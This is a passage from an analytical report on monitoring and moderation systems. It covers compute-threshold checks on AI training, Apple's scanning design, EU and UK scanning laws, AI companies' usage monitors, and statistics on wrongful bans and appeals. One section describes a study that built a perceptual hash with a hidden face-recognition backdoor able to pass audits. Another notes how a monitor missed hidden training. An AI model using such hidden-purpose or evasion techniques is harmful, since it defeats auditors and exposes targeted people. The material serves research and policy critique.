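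Such guesses can be unreliable. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet predicted text almost equally well after the first stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability because of what the company did in later stages.

Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 operations. That would catch more of the capable models, but also more large, inefficient ones that pose little danger. On the assumptions used above, 3,200 chips could reach it in 90 days, which would put many more customers under suspicion. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, but sensibly lets the developer argue that its model doesn't.

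Moving the line won't help if training becomes harder to define. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may become an unreliable boundary for rules, because developers increasingly improve results by using more computing power while the model is answering.

### What the accused can show

Developers keep their training figures secret because rivals could learn from them. In its disclosure, Anthropic gave a ceiling for most of its models without the exact numbers. An accused firm could protect its figures this way too, although its accusers would reasonably want someone to check the ceiling.

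To clear itself, the firm needs records from before the accusation. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies log the chip-hours, chip type, model and purpose of every workload, and publish only a summary. They think a determined company could cheat the basic version, but that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all chip-hours, a company that uses 500 million a year could still hide 30 million. On the earlier assumptions, that is enough for four runs of 10^25 operations but too little for one of 10^26, so the audit could clear the company if the threshold were 10^26 but not if it were 10^25.

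An outside assessor can examine the confidential part. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but its terms would also suit a dispute over computing. Anthropic could remove secrets from the published report, and METR, an independent evaluation group, could disclose that it had done so and whether the conclusions depended on the missing material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers had to trust METR's judgement. That may be acceptable for a company, but it is a lot to ask of two hostile governments. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* promises to admit evaluators from several organisations, which would make trust in any one of them less important.

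A state could let inspectors pick some of its declared jobs and watch them run again while a meter compares the power use. Kimpson notes that rerunning declared work greatly narrows the estimate of how much computing an operator could be hiding. The inspectors would also have to witness the original recordings. In Kimpson's tests, adding 18 windows of training to the 340 used to set the alarm threshold made the monitor miss one form of hidden training, so the absence of an alarm isn't enough to clear an operator.

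The accused may also have good reason to refuse a very detailed measurement, because researchers have recovered the design and even the contents of models from chips' physical emissions. A coarser measurement may be enough. When Gargiulo and Kulp used 256 times fewer samples per second, accuracy fell only from 97% to 95%, though they didn't test how much someone could still learn about a model from the coarser recordings.

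Inspecting known chips cannot prove that a country has no secret data centre. An accuser should therefore have to name a site, an account or a period, so that the accused has a specific claim to answer.

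## How monitoring systems acquire new purposes

Inspectors who install a power meter to detect forbidden training runs could later use its readings to track a rival's ordinary business. Apple feared a similar expansion when it abandoned its photo scanner. This kind of expansion takes four forms, each supported by a different kind of evidence.

| What grows | Example | Evidence that it has happened |
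|---|---|---|
| Content | A scanner for known abuse images starts to look for grooming in text | Two dated versions of the rules, or a flag on something the published rules allowed |
| Consequences | A flag that used to block a reply now leads to a police report | Two dated enforcement policies, or a penalty that no policy mentioned |
| Recipients | A company that kept its flags to itself starts to share them | Warrants, contracts or disclosure reports that name the new recipient |
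| Places | A scanner moves from a company's servers to its customers' phones | Analysis of the software showing which files it reads |

Evidence that a monitoring system acquired a new purpose has to show a change that took place. A scanner that could search for protest posters is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that anyone has searched for them. The system's original purpose also matters. Abelson and colleagues describe Green Dam, a program that China required on all PCs sold there from 2009. The government advertised it as a pornography filter, but it also searched for terms such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned spiritual movement, and reported them to the authorities. Green Dam had this hidden purpose from the beginning, which is worse than adding one later and harder to find by comparing versions.

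Governments and companies also openly expand what their systems monitor. When a parliament votes to add an offence to a scanning law, people can read the text, challenge it in court and vote against its supporters. The expansion may still be a bad idea, and several small public steps can lead to a system that nobody would have accepted at the start. But opponents know what has changed, which they wouldn't if someone added an entry to a secret list.

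### A purpose that outsiders can't inspect

Abelson and colleagues argue that a scanner's purpose depends entirely on the list or model it uses. For child abuse images, the list has to stay secret because the pictures are illegal to possess, and the model has to stay secret because an attacker might extract the training pictures from it. Users therefore can't find out what the scanner is looking for, and whoever supplies the list or model can change the target with a routine update.

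Abelson and colleagues also predict what governments and courts will do: "Once capabilities are built, reasons will be found to make use of them." A court might order a company to block intimate pictures shared without consent, and copyright owners might then ask for infringing copies to be blocked too. They contrast scanners with machines whose limits are easier to see, such as a speed camera that measures cars at one spot or a photocopier that will not copy banknotes. Abelson and colleagues want scanners to have similar limits on what they search for, where they search, who sets the targets and who receives the alerts.

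The technical half of this argument is very strong, and it applies to scanning on servers as well as on phones. The prediction also has some support. In December 2016, seven years after PhotoDNA came into use against child abuse, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared list of fingerprints for terrorist pictures and videos. However, this extension was public and used a separate list, while the researchers worry most about secret extensions.

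### Apple's answers

Apple had assumed from the start that someone might put an innocent picture on the list, by mistake or under coercion. Its review offered several protections, some of which outsiders could have checked.

| Protection | What outsiders could have checked | What they would have had to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Entries from organisations in two countries | That the list contained only entries both had supplied | That the organisations were independent and the pictures showed abuse |
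| One list for all users | That the same signed operating system went to everyone | That Apple would refuse a country that demanded its own version |
| A published checksum | That the list on a phone was the one Apple had announced | What the entries showed |
| A threshold of 30 matches | That Apple's servers couldn't open any matches below it | That Apple wouldn't lower it without good reason |
| Human review | Almost nothing | That reviewers were honest and free from government orders |

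The checksum is a short cryptographic fingerprint of the whole list, and changing a single entry changes it. A customer could have compared the checksum on the phone with the one on Apple's website, so Apple could not easily have given one dissident a different list. But the checksum would have changed with every legitimate update, and nobody could have determined from a new checksum whether the new entries were abuse images or posters.

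The system's mathematics therefore protected customers against some kinds of secret cheating within the current version, but it couldn't stop Apple from releasing a different version later. For instance, Apple promised to scan only photos being uploaded to iCloud, yet Abelson and colleagues point out that a small change would let the scanner search everything on the phone. Only law, public pressure and Apple's own resolve could prevent that change.

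The researchers doubt Apple's resolve because the company has given in before. It moved its Chinese customers' iCloud data to data centres under the control of a state-owned company, and it removed an opposition voting app from its Russian store. They also ask what Apple would do if Russia and Belarus both submitted the same entries. 9to5Mac quotes Apple's reply that wrongly listed pictures would have no effect unless someone also told its reviewers which ones to flag and forced them to comply. That requirement would hinder a secret operation, but it would not stop a government that can openly give orders to Apple's reviewers.

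Even so, Apple's design would have made abuse easier to notice. To add a picture to the list, a government would have needed a worldwide software update, a second country's help and cooperative reviewers. A company that scans on its own servers can change its list or model for one country, or even one customer, without outsiders being able to tell.

### A face hidden in a fingerprint

Inspecting the list may not be enough if the fingerprinting software itself has a second purpose. In *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose*, Jain, Creţu and colleagues (2023) built such software to show that it was possible. They imagined an attacker, such as a government agency, that both supplies the software that messaging apps must install and sees the pictures it flags.

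The researchers trained a neural network to give similar fingerprints to copies of a picture, as any perceptual hash should, and also to all photos of one chosen person. They averaged the fingerprints of 100 photos of that person, then slightly altered a picture of a dog, which stood in for an abuse image, until its fingerprint matched the average. Once that picture is on the list, the scanner flags new photos of the person. The altered picture still looks like the original, so an auditor who checks the list would see only an image that belongs there.

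They repeated this for ten people and compared the results with ten ordinary models. The table gives the median for each group.

| Test | Ordinary model | Model with hidden purpose |
|---|---:|---:|
| Copies of listed pictures found | 49.5% | 49.3% |
| Matches that were real copies | 90.2% | 90.7% |
| New photos of the chosen person recognised | 1.2% | 67.2% |
| New photos of other people recognised | 1.1% | 0.5% |
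| False matches per million ordinary pictures | 2,873 | 2,774 |

To find the hidden face recognition, an auditor would have to guess who the chosen person was and test photos of them. Testing how well the software found copies, or counting its false alarms, would reveal nothing wrong. Nor would a general test for face recognition, because the software recognises only that person. Having somebody independent train the model would be a more reliable defence. Jain and colleagues also think a second purpose would be harder to hide in older fingerprints such as PDQ, whose designers wrote the rules by hand, but these are worse at finding copies.

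The experiment's rate of 2,774 false matches per million pictures would make a scanner useless in practice, since it is about 90,000 times the rate Apple measured for NeuralHash. But at stricter thresholds, the model still recognised about 66% of the chosen person's photos. One model could also recognise all ten people, although in only 51% of their photos. The study proves that someone could build such a scanner, but it doesn't suggest that anyone has.

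Apple's two-country rule might not have stopped this attack, because the attacker could circulate a real abuse image, altered in the same way, until organisations in both countries added it to their lists in good faith. Apple's second fingerprint check would probably have rejected the chosen person's photos, unless the attacker had supplied that fingerprint too.

A hidden purpose would also produce false accusations. Adding the chosen person's entries raised the number of false matches on ordinary pictures by roughly 0.3 per million. People share 4.5 billion pictures on large encrypted services each day, so this would mean about 1,350 more false matches daily. If the person appeared in 100 of the day's pictures, the scanner would find 67 of them, and fewer than 5% of its matches would be right. The people in the wrongly matched pictures could hardly appeal, because the face search would not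 be officially acknowledged.

### How the EU's scanning law grew and shrank

The EU's temporary exception of 2021 covered new abuse images and grooming as well as known images, so companies could move from fingerprints towards classifiers, which make more mistakes, without a change in the law. The Commission's 2022 proposal for a permanent law would have gone much further by letting authorities order services to search for all three kinds of material, even where *end-to-end encryption* lets only the sender and recipient read a message. Abelson and colleagues noted that the proposal praised such encryption, but that a service could obey an order only by giving it up or scanning on people's devices.

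Since then the plan has mostly shrunk. In November 2025 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, dropped the explicit obligation to scan. Critics quoted in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) objected that services would still face indirect pressure to scan "voluntarily". The following March, the European Parliament voted against letting software assess unknown private content, by a majority of one.

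Parliament and Council then failed to agree to extend the temporary exception, and it expired on 3 April 2026. Four companies said they would keep scanning anyway. Their decision added no new content or recipients, but it shows that monitoring may continue after the law that allowed it expires. An expiry date works only if a regulator is willing to enforce it, which here would have meant telling companies to stop looking for abused children.

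The gap lasted more than three months. The European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from the ePrivacy directive* (2026), adopted on 9 July, restored the exception until 3 April 2028 but excluded any communication to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". Because of the words "will be", the exclusion also covers a message that a phone might scan before encrypting it. The Council accepted this exclusion, according to CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse*.

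The renewed law also limits the other kinds of growth. Companies may scan only for child sexual abuse, and may not scan audio. Software that reads text may look for patterns that suggest abuse but must not be able to work out what the conversation is about. A person must confirm new images and suspected grooming before the company reports them, although the law doesn't require this for known images. Companies must tell the Commission which organisations receive their reports, and the Commission must publish the names. In 2020, EU governments mentioned terrorism and organised crime when they discussed access to encrypted messages. This law covers neither, so it hasn't expanded in the way critics feared most.

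The scope of the permanent law could still widen or narrow. According to the anoni.net community's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), a leaked German cable of 18 November shows at least nine governments in favour of voluntary scanning for known images, new images and grooming. Others would leave out grooming, and some want known images only. Parliament wants to limit searches to known images and specific users, and to require a judge's prior approval.

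Parliament's version would probably lead to far fewer false accusations, because it would examine only suspects and rely on fingerprints. But it would also miss offenders whom nobody suspects, and children whose abuse appears only in new pictures. France and Hungary have called the detection of grooming a red line for similar reasons.

Negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out, but that became uncertain in the last days of the talks. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reports on a leaked proposal from Ireland, which chairs the Council, to remove the explicit protection of encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could allow scanning on people's devices. Nearly 600 scientists signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat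 Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026). *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law* (O’Keeffe, 2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, on the other side, told the Irish government that children would be at risk unless negotiators agreed "without delay". The negotiators' final meeting is due on 8 December 2026. If they fail to agree, the temporary law stays in force until 2028.

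### Britain's powers over private messages

Britain did the opposite and wrote a broad power into law first. Its Online Safety Act of 2023 lets the regulator, Ofcom, order a service to use approved technology to find abuse images, in private messages as well as public posts. Shortly before the Act passed, a minister told Parliament that Ofcom would order this only if it was technically feasible and the technology met minimum accuracy standards. But unlike the EU's temporary law, the Act does not exempt encrypted messages. A later government could therefore start scanning on phones without asking Parliament for a new power, once Ofcom had approved a suitable tool.

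In December 2025 the British government also said it wanted to stop children from taking, sharing or viewing nude pictures on their phones. A filter that did this would bring monitoring to a new place but might not give the results to anyone new. Apple designed a similar classifier in 2021, which warned children about sexual pictures in their messages. It sent no information to Apple or the police, but it notified the parents of children under 13 if the child went ahead. Abelson and colleagues objected that these notices could reveal a gay child's private life to hostile parents. If a filter only blocks pictures, a wrong guess is a nuisance rather than an accusation, so anyone assessing a device filter should ask whether it can send a report to anybody.

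### New rules for AI users

AI companies can extend their monitoring much faster than a parliament can. A company that uses a language model as a monitor may need only to add a paragraph to the model's instructions. To add a new category to its weapons classifiers, Anthropic starts by adding a few lines to the list of forbidden content used to produce their training examples. The argument about secret lists also applies here, because outsiders can't read the instructions or run the classifiers.

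They can compare versions of the published usage policies, which have become stricter in some ways and looser in others. In 2025 Anthropic added rules on hacking and on the misuse of AI agents, named high-yield explosives alongside chemical and nuclear weapons, and relaxed a broad ban on political content. OpenAI removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024 but continued to forbid people to develop weapons with its models. But a policy doesn't show what the monitors look for. A company can enforce an old rule with a new classifier, or publish a new rule that it never checks.

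The consequences of monitoring have also grown. After the attack in Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI loosened its criteria for telling the police about a user. It announced the change, so this was a reform rather than a secret expansion, but the people it affects may have written their messages under the older criteria.

In October 2026 Anthropic introduced a rule about users who repeatedly abuse its model. A monitor for such a rule has to distinguish cruelty from swearing by someone whose files an agent has just deleted, and from dialogue a novelist writes for a violent character. Requiring repetition protects people who lose their temper once, but it protects the novelist less, because one story may trigger several false flags.

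### Why a new category makes more flags wrong

Extending a monitor can lower its precision even if its error rates stay the same. The chatbot monitor from the earlier example produced 99 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones in ten million conversations. If the company adds a separate monitor with the same error rates for an offence ten times as rare, it gains about ten correct flags and another 10,000 false ones. About one in 1,000 of the new flags is correct, and overall precision falls from 1% to about 0.5%.

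Error rates may also rise in practice, as they seem to have done when Anthropic extended its classifier from chemical weapons to four kinds of weapon.

If a definition is vague, a monitor's precision also depends on how the reviewer interprets that definition. Suppose a monitor flags 1,000 conversations for abusing the model. A reviewer who counts every insult might confirm 600 of them, a precision of 60%, while one who counts only sustained cruelty might confirm 60, a precision of 6%. Abelson and colleagues give a more serious example. They note that Europol, the EU's police agency, searches text for some 5,000 words connected with drugs and guns, and they expect that a scanner using such a list on everyone's phone would flag many journalists, hunters and crime writers.

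A company can also raise its precision by forbidding more. If it banned all violent fiction, its false flags on thrillers would count as correct, and its published precision would rise while more harmless people lost their accounts. Precision figures from different years are therefore comparable only if the rules stayed the same, and a company that publishes them should give the date of the rules it used.

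### Who else can read the chats

A monitor's results and the conversations behind them can also reach people the user never had in mind. In 2025, US Homeland Security investigators obtained a warrant ordering OpenAI to identify the person behind two harmless prompts, which a suspect in a child abuse case had mentioned to an undercover agent. No monitor had flagged the prompts. Because the investigators already had a suspect and a judge's approval, this was an ordinary search of stored records, not an expansion of the monitor's purpose.

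A copyright dispute affected many more people. In May 2025 a judge hearing the *New York Times*'s case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had deleted themselves. The duty to keep new chats ended that September, but the court later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million chats after removing details that identified users. None of those users had been accused of anything. OpenAI had to disclose their chats because the records existed and were relevant to someone else's lawsuit.

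False flags increase this exposure because companies keep flagged material longer. If Anthropic's classifiers flagged a conversation, retention rules the company published in 2025 allowed it to keep the conversation for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. It normally removed other chats within 30 days of the user deleting them. A novelist whose murder scene triggers a classifier may therefore leave a record that police or a court can demand years later, even if nobody at the company acts on the flag.

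The EU's temporary law is stricter. It limits storage to 12 months after detection and lists the purposes for which a company may keep the material, such as reporting it, handling a complaint or answering a police request about child abuse offences. But it covers messages between people, so someone who talks to a chatbot must rely on general data protection law and the company's own policy. As soon as a reviewer clears a conversation, AI companies could reduce the risk by deleting its flag and score and returning it to the normal deletion schedule.

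## What appeals reveal and what they must provide

Many wrongly banned people have their case reviewed again only if they appeal. Counts of successful appeals are also the closest AI companies come to publishing an error figure for their bans. Anthropic discloses how many accounts it bans, how many users appeal and how many bans it reverses. The last two columns of the table are calculated from its rounded figures.

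| Half-year | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Overturn rate | Reversals as a share of bans |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's bans and appeals both grew nearly eightfold, while reversals grew 25-fold. Anthropic may have banned a larger share of innocent people, or its reviewers may have become better at recognising them. One large mistake that it later undid could also have produced thousands of reversals.

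The totals may not cover the same things throughout. Anthropic described bans for breaches of its usage policy when it published its figures for late 2024, and again in August 2025. By January 2026, it also listed breaches of its terms of service and of its rules on supported countries. That change came before the jump in bans, so it doesn't explain the jump by itself.

Anthropic warns on its support page that replies to appeals are taking longer than normal, so many of the 398,000 appeals may still have been undecided at the end of June. If so, the success rate among decided appeals was higher than 10.6%.

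### Between 42,000 and 1.2 million

Dividing the 42,000 reversals by the 11.4 million bans gives 0.37%, which is the true error rate only if everyone Anthropic wrongly banned appealed and won. Applying the 10.6% overturn rate to all the bans gives 1.2 million wrongful ones, but that assumes the people who appealed were typical of those who didn't.

Neither assumption is plausible. A paying customer who has done nothing wrong is more likely to appeal than someone who opened a hundred accounts to send spam, so 10.6% is probably too high for bans as a whole. But some innocent people won't appeal, because they give up on a free account, miss the email or expect nobody to read an appeal, so 0.37% is probably too low.

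If every reversal was correct, the number of wrongful bans is

reversals / (a × w)

where a is the share of wrongly banned people who appeal and w is the share of their appeals that succeed. If half of them appeal and all of those win, there were 84,000 wrongful bans, or 0.7% of the total. If one in ten appeals and half of those win, there were 840,000, or 7.4%. Anthropic's figures are compatible with both.

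A low overturn rate does not prove accuracy. A company could reach 0% by rejecting every appeal, and its rate would rise if it started to read appeals properly.

### Complaints about scanning in Europe

The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), the source of the companies' error ratios for scanning, also gives the number of complaints from EU users. Meta's figures cover pictures and other items, while Google's and Yubo's cover accounts.

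| Company and year | Complaints | Reversals | Overturn rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Meta, 2023 | about 254,500 | about 11,600 | 4.6% |
| Meta, 2024 | about 76,900 | about 1,800 | 2.3% |
| Google, 2023 | 297 | 10 | 3.4% |
| Google, 2024 | 216 | 19 | 8.8% |
| Yubo, 2023 | 1,159 | about 50 | 4.3% |
| Yubo, 2024 | 31 | 0 | 0% |

Google's overturn rate more than doubled in a year when its reviewers rejected a smaller share of fingerprint matches than before. The two rates can move in opposite directions because the rejection rate covers only fingerprint matches, while users can also appeal mistakes by classifiers or reviewers.

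How often people contest a decision varies widely between companies. Google received 216 complaints in 2024 and reported 503 accounts for abuse material, so perhaps two in five of those users complained. At Meta, users contested about 5% of the items, and at Anthropic about 3.5% of the bans. A Google account can hold someone's email and family photos, which is a good reason to try to get it back. Because of these differences, ranking companies by overturn rate would be meaningless.

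Complaints to Yubo fell by 97%, although it still identified 4,484 cases in 2024, compared with 7,720 suspensions the year before. Its moderators rejected 13% of the software's flags in 2024, so the software was still making mistakes. The fall in complaints seems more likely to come from a change in how Yubo accepts or counts them than from a sudden loss of interest among its users.

### Auditing the bans that nobody contests

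A company can measure its mistakes without waiting for people to complain. About 11 million of Anthropic's bans in early 2026 drew no appeal. Suppose the company picked 2,000 of them at random and had experienced reviewers decide each case afresh. If they found 40 wrongful bans, the estimated error rate would be 2%, or 220,000 accounts. The 95% confidence interval would be about 1.5% to 2.7%, or 160,000 to 300,000 accounts, which is still wide but far narrower than 42,000 to 1.2 million. If they found no wrongful bans, the rule of three would put the upper limit at 0.15%, or about 16,500 accounts.

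Reviewing 2,000 cases at 15 minutes each would take 500 hours, roughly three months' work for one person. The company should publish the interval as well as the estimate, and draw a separate sample for each reason for banning. If most bans are for fake accounts, a single sample of 2,000 might include only two or three people banned over violence or weapons. Referrals to the police are few enough to audit in full, at least at OpenAI's rate of a little over 200 in a quarter.

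Auditors make mistakes too. If they wrongly labelled 1% of justified bans as mistakes, that would account for about 20 of the 40 they found. Having a second team judge some of the same cases would give the company a rough idea of how often auditors make this error.

Missing context is harder to deal with. Google's reviewers saw a father's medical photographs of his son and thought they showed abuse, and an auditor with the same file might well have agreed. Auditors should write to some of the people in the sample and ask for their account. They should also recheck a sample of rejected appeals, since the father appealed and lost.

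Meta has published estimates that don't depend on counting successful appeals. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026) quotes Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, who thought that one or two in every ten removals might have been mistakes in December 2024, when the company was removing millions of posts each day. More recently, Meta reported that its wrongful removals were less than 0.1% of everything people post in a quarter. Both figures could describe the same system, because the first is a share of removals and the second is a share of all posts. For example, if Meta removes 0.5% of posts and one removal in ten is wrong, its wrongful removals are 0.05% of all posts.

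### How appeals fail

In March 2026 Meta told Camille Hanson that it was about to delete her Facebook and Instagram accounts for fraud and deception. She and her husband used the accounts, which had nearly a million followers, to run an English-teaching business from Portugal. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an automated review rejected her appeal a week later. Meta said that it would permanently delete her information and that she could not request another review. That same month, it had announced that AI would do more to judge accounts and handle appeals. More than 60,000 people have since signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

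According to SmarterArticles, Meta rejected an appeal from Jasmine Ault of Toronto within minutes in September, and she never learned which rule her Facebook account had supposedly broken. She then paid US$14.99 for a subscription, hoping to reach a person, but got another chatbot, which closed her request. Nobody outside Meta knows why it disabled her accounts. She suspects that a hacker had tried to get in, which a human reviewer could have investigated.

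Meta says that its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than its staff and catch 10% more violations, and that older tools banned the five accounts the *New York Times* asked about. The 13% figure could well be true, but it doesn't show how many mistakes remain, and users still need a way to appeal even if first decisions are usually right. If software from the same company also decides the appeal, it may make the same mistake again.

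Innocent users of Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, stayed banned even though people were checking its software's flags. The software compares uploads with known harmful material, and it matched harmless pictures of grids, including chessboards and screenshots of the game Minecraft. These look like natural collisions in a working system. Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* quotes Discord's explanation that the software should have paused the user's uploads until someone had reviewed the picture, but a bug banned the account instead and then stopped the ban from lifting automatically.

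A Discord bug affected around 8,200 accounts from May 2026 until early July and another 200 in a single weekend. Discord then restored the accounts. One user reported being permanently suspended for child abuse material over a Minecraft screenshot (Dellinger, 2026, *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images*). Discord has more than 200 million monthly users, so the bug affected at most about one in 24,000. A daily search for accounts that reviewers had cleared but that were still banned would have exposed it almost immediately.

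AI companies have locked out whole organisations. In April 2026 Anthropic cut off about 60 employees of Belo, a financial technology firm. Its email mentioned a breach of its usage policy but didn't specify the rule. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) reports that the only way to appeal was an online form. Anthropic restored access after 15 hours. By then, Belo's chief executive had complained publicly. The OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026) classes the suspension as a false positive.

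In *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, alpinisme, who works at an agricultural technology firm, describes a similar ban on about 70 colleagues. Each received a separate email with a link for a personal appeal, so alpinisme at first searched their own recent activity for the cause. A day and a half later, the firm had received no reply. Its separate account for building software on Claude kept working, and a renewal bill arrived, but the administrators could no longer log in to see it. This comes from one employee's forum post, and Anthropic may have had a reason the employee didn't know about. Anthropic's support page offers a "Request a review" button for organisations on hold, which is better than dozens of individual forms.

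### Do companies need to keep their reasons secret?

There are two plausible arguments for telling a banned user very little. An offender might use a detailed explanation to avoid detection next time. And a fraud ring with hundreds of accounts could compare the notices and work out how the company linked the accounts.

Both are good arguments for hiding how a detector works, but not for hiding which rule a user is accused of breaking. Offenders usually know what they did, so naming the rule tells them very little, while an innocent person may have no other way to learn what the accusation is. The employee of the agricultural firm could only guess that conversations about fertiliser or satellites were to blame. Anyone who wants to find out what a chatbot's safeguards block can also learn more by testing prompts than by waiting for a ban.

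Showing users the exact message that triggered a flag is riskier, because a ring with many accounts could send slightly different versions and see which ones avoid a flag. A company could reveal the message only after the user has appealed and shown that they are a real person. Some rings use stolen identities and could pass that check, so in fraud cases the company might have to show the most sensitive evidence to an outside reviewer instead of the user. Secrecy can also make sense temporarily while the police investigate a threat.

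Appeals are less accurate when users aren't told which rule was applied to them. In October 2026, Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reported complaints from people who had proved their identity with Russian documents. One was a paying subscriber in New Zealand, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026). Anthropic hasn't confirmed that nationality was the reason. Its published rule forbids creating an account from an unsupported location, and someone with a Russian passport may live elsewhere. If Anthropic told these users that it doubted where they lived, they could send proof of address. If the passport itself was the reason, knowing that would let them stop appealing.

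### The rights that European law provides

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, makes some of this a legal duty. Under Article 17, a service that removes content or suspends an account must tell the user the facts behind the decision, the rule it applied, whether it used automation and how to object. The article exempts deceptive high-volume commercial content, such as spam. Article 20 gives users of online platforms at least six months to complain to the company free of charge, and bars the company from deciding complaints by automated means alone. Under Article 21, users can take the dispute to an independent certified body, whose decisions don't bind the company.

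According to the European Commission, users have exercised these rights to challenge 165 million decisions through the companies' own appeals processes, and the companies reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million. That rate is far above Anthropic's 10.6%, but it covers every kind of post and penalty on many services, and it has the same weakness as any other overturn rate.

Hanson runs her business from Portugal, so she should have had all three rights. If software alone rejected her appeal, Meta probably broke Article 20. Enforcement of that article is uncertain enough that the Commission received a parliamentary question about it in January 2026 (European Parliament, *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, 2026).

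An outside body might not have helped her much. Appeals Centre Europe is one of the largest such bodies, and its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers the year to March 2026. The centre has received more than 14,000 requests to review suspended accounts since it began accepting them in mid-2025. Over 5,000 fell within its remit, but it could review fewer than 150 because the platforms usually didn't supply the content that had led to the suspension. It disagreed with the platform in 35% of the cases it reviewed. That rate can't be assumed to hold for the other eligible requests, because the sample is small and includes only cases for which a platform found the evidence.

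When a platform sends nothing, the centre issues a default decision in the user's favour. Of its about 10,300 decisions, 7,378 were defaults. Counting these as the platforms' mistakes would give an overturn rate of 88%. The rate was 59% in the cases where someone examined the content, including complaints about posts that platforms had left up. In those of the examined cases where the platform had removed a post, it was 52%.

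Winning an appeal may not change the outcome. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, examines User Rights, a certified dispute settlement body in Berlin for which Eder and Russo work. The final outcome matched User Rights' recommendation in nearly 90% of cases at TikTok, but in only about 13% at Meta. Since the decisions aren't binding, a platform can withhold the evidence, lose by default and leave the ban in place.

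These rights extend only partly to chatbots. Articles 20 and 21 apply to platforms that spread users' content to the public, and a chatbot doesn't do this with private conversations. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) states that only some aspects of Claude.ai fall under the DSA. Article 17 also covers services that store users' content, so it might apply to saved chats. Appeals Centre Europe handles disputes about six social networks but no chatbots.

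EU data protection law may therefore matter more to someone banned by a chatbot company. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may still automate such a decision if, for example, it is necessary for a contract with that person. The company must then let them give their view, contest the result and have a human intervene. Losing one's livelihood very likely counts as a significant effect, but losing a free chatbot account may not. These rights belong to individuals, so a company such as Belo couldn't rely on them.

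An employer or platform can't satisfy the rule by having someone click "confirm". In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud, and found that the human involvement was little more than symbolic. It also rejected trade secrets as a reason for not giving the drivers an explanation. Later that year, the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a classifier's score might count if reviewers nearly always confirm it.

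### Building an appeal that works

A fair appeal starts with a notice that names the rule, the account and the approximate date of the conduct, and states whether software made the decision. If the account belongs to an organisation, the notice should go to its administrator, and the ban should at first cover only the person whose activity triggered the flag. OpenAI already gives developers a chance to remove an offending user, and a similar policy might have let most of Belo's staff keep working.

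The user must be able to *submit evidence*, and the reviewer must respond to it. The San Francisco father explained his son's infection to Google, which refused his appeal without giving a reason. If the reviewer had been required to say why the explanation was insufficient, Google might have asked for the doctor's messages. Users should also be able to submit new evidence after a final refusal. Meta told Hanson that she couldn't request another review, and Google kept the father's account closed even after he sent it the police report that cleared him.

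Only a person who isn't bound by the first decision should be able to reject an appeal. That person should read the conversation and the user's explanation before seeing the classifier's score or the first reviewer's verdict, because people easily defer to both. At 15 minutes each, reading all 398,000 appeals that Anthropic received in half a year would take about 99,500 hours, or the work of roughly 100 people. Software could reduce that work by granting the clearest appeals. The company can usually ban someone again if the software wrongly lets them back in, but an innocent person whose appeal is wrongly rejected may have no further recourse.

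*Deadlines* need consequences. Appeals Centre Europe takes 65 days on average, which is a long time to go without tools one needs for work, and platforms lose little by never answering it. For less serious breaches, a company that misses its own deadline could restore the account until it decides. It couldn't safely do this for threats or abuse material, because offenders would flood it with appeals to get their accounts back. In those cases, a company that misses its deadline should send the case to a senior or outside reviewer. But not everyone has access to an outside reviewer. Appeals Centre Europe, for example, accepts no disputes about child abuse material or hacked accounts. Constantin reports that hackers seized the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs a Juneteenth group in New York, and that Meta deleted them over alleged child exploitation material. Her attempts to get them back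 failed until the *New York Times* intervened.

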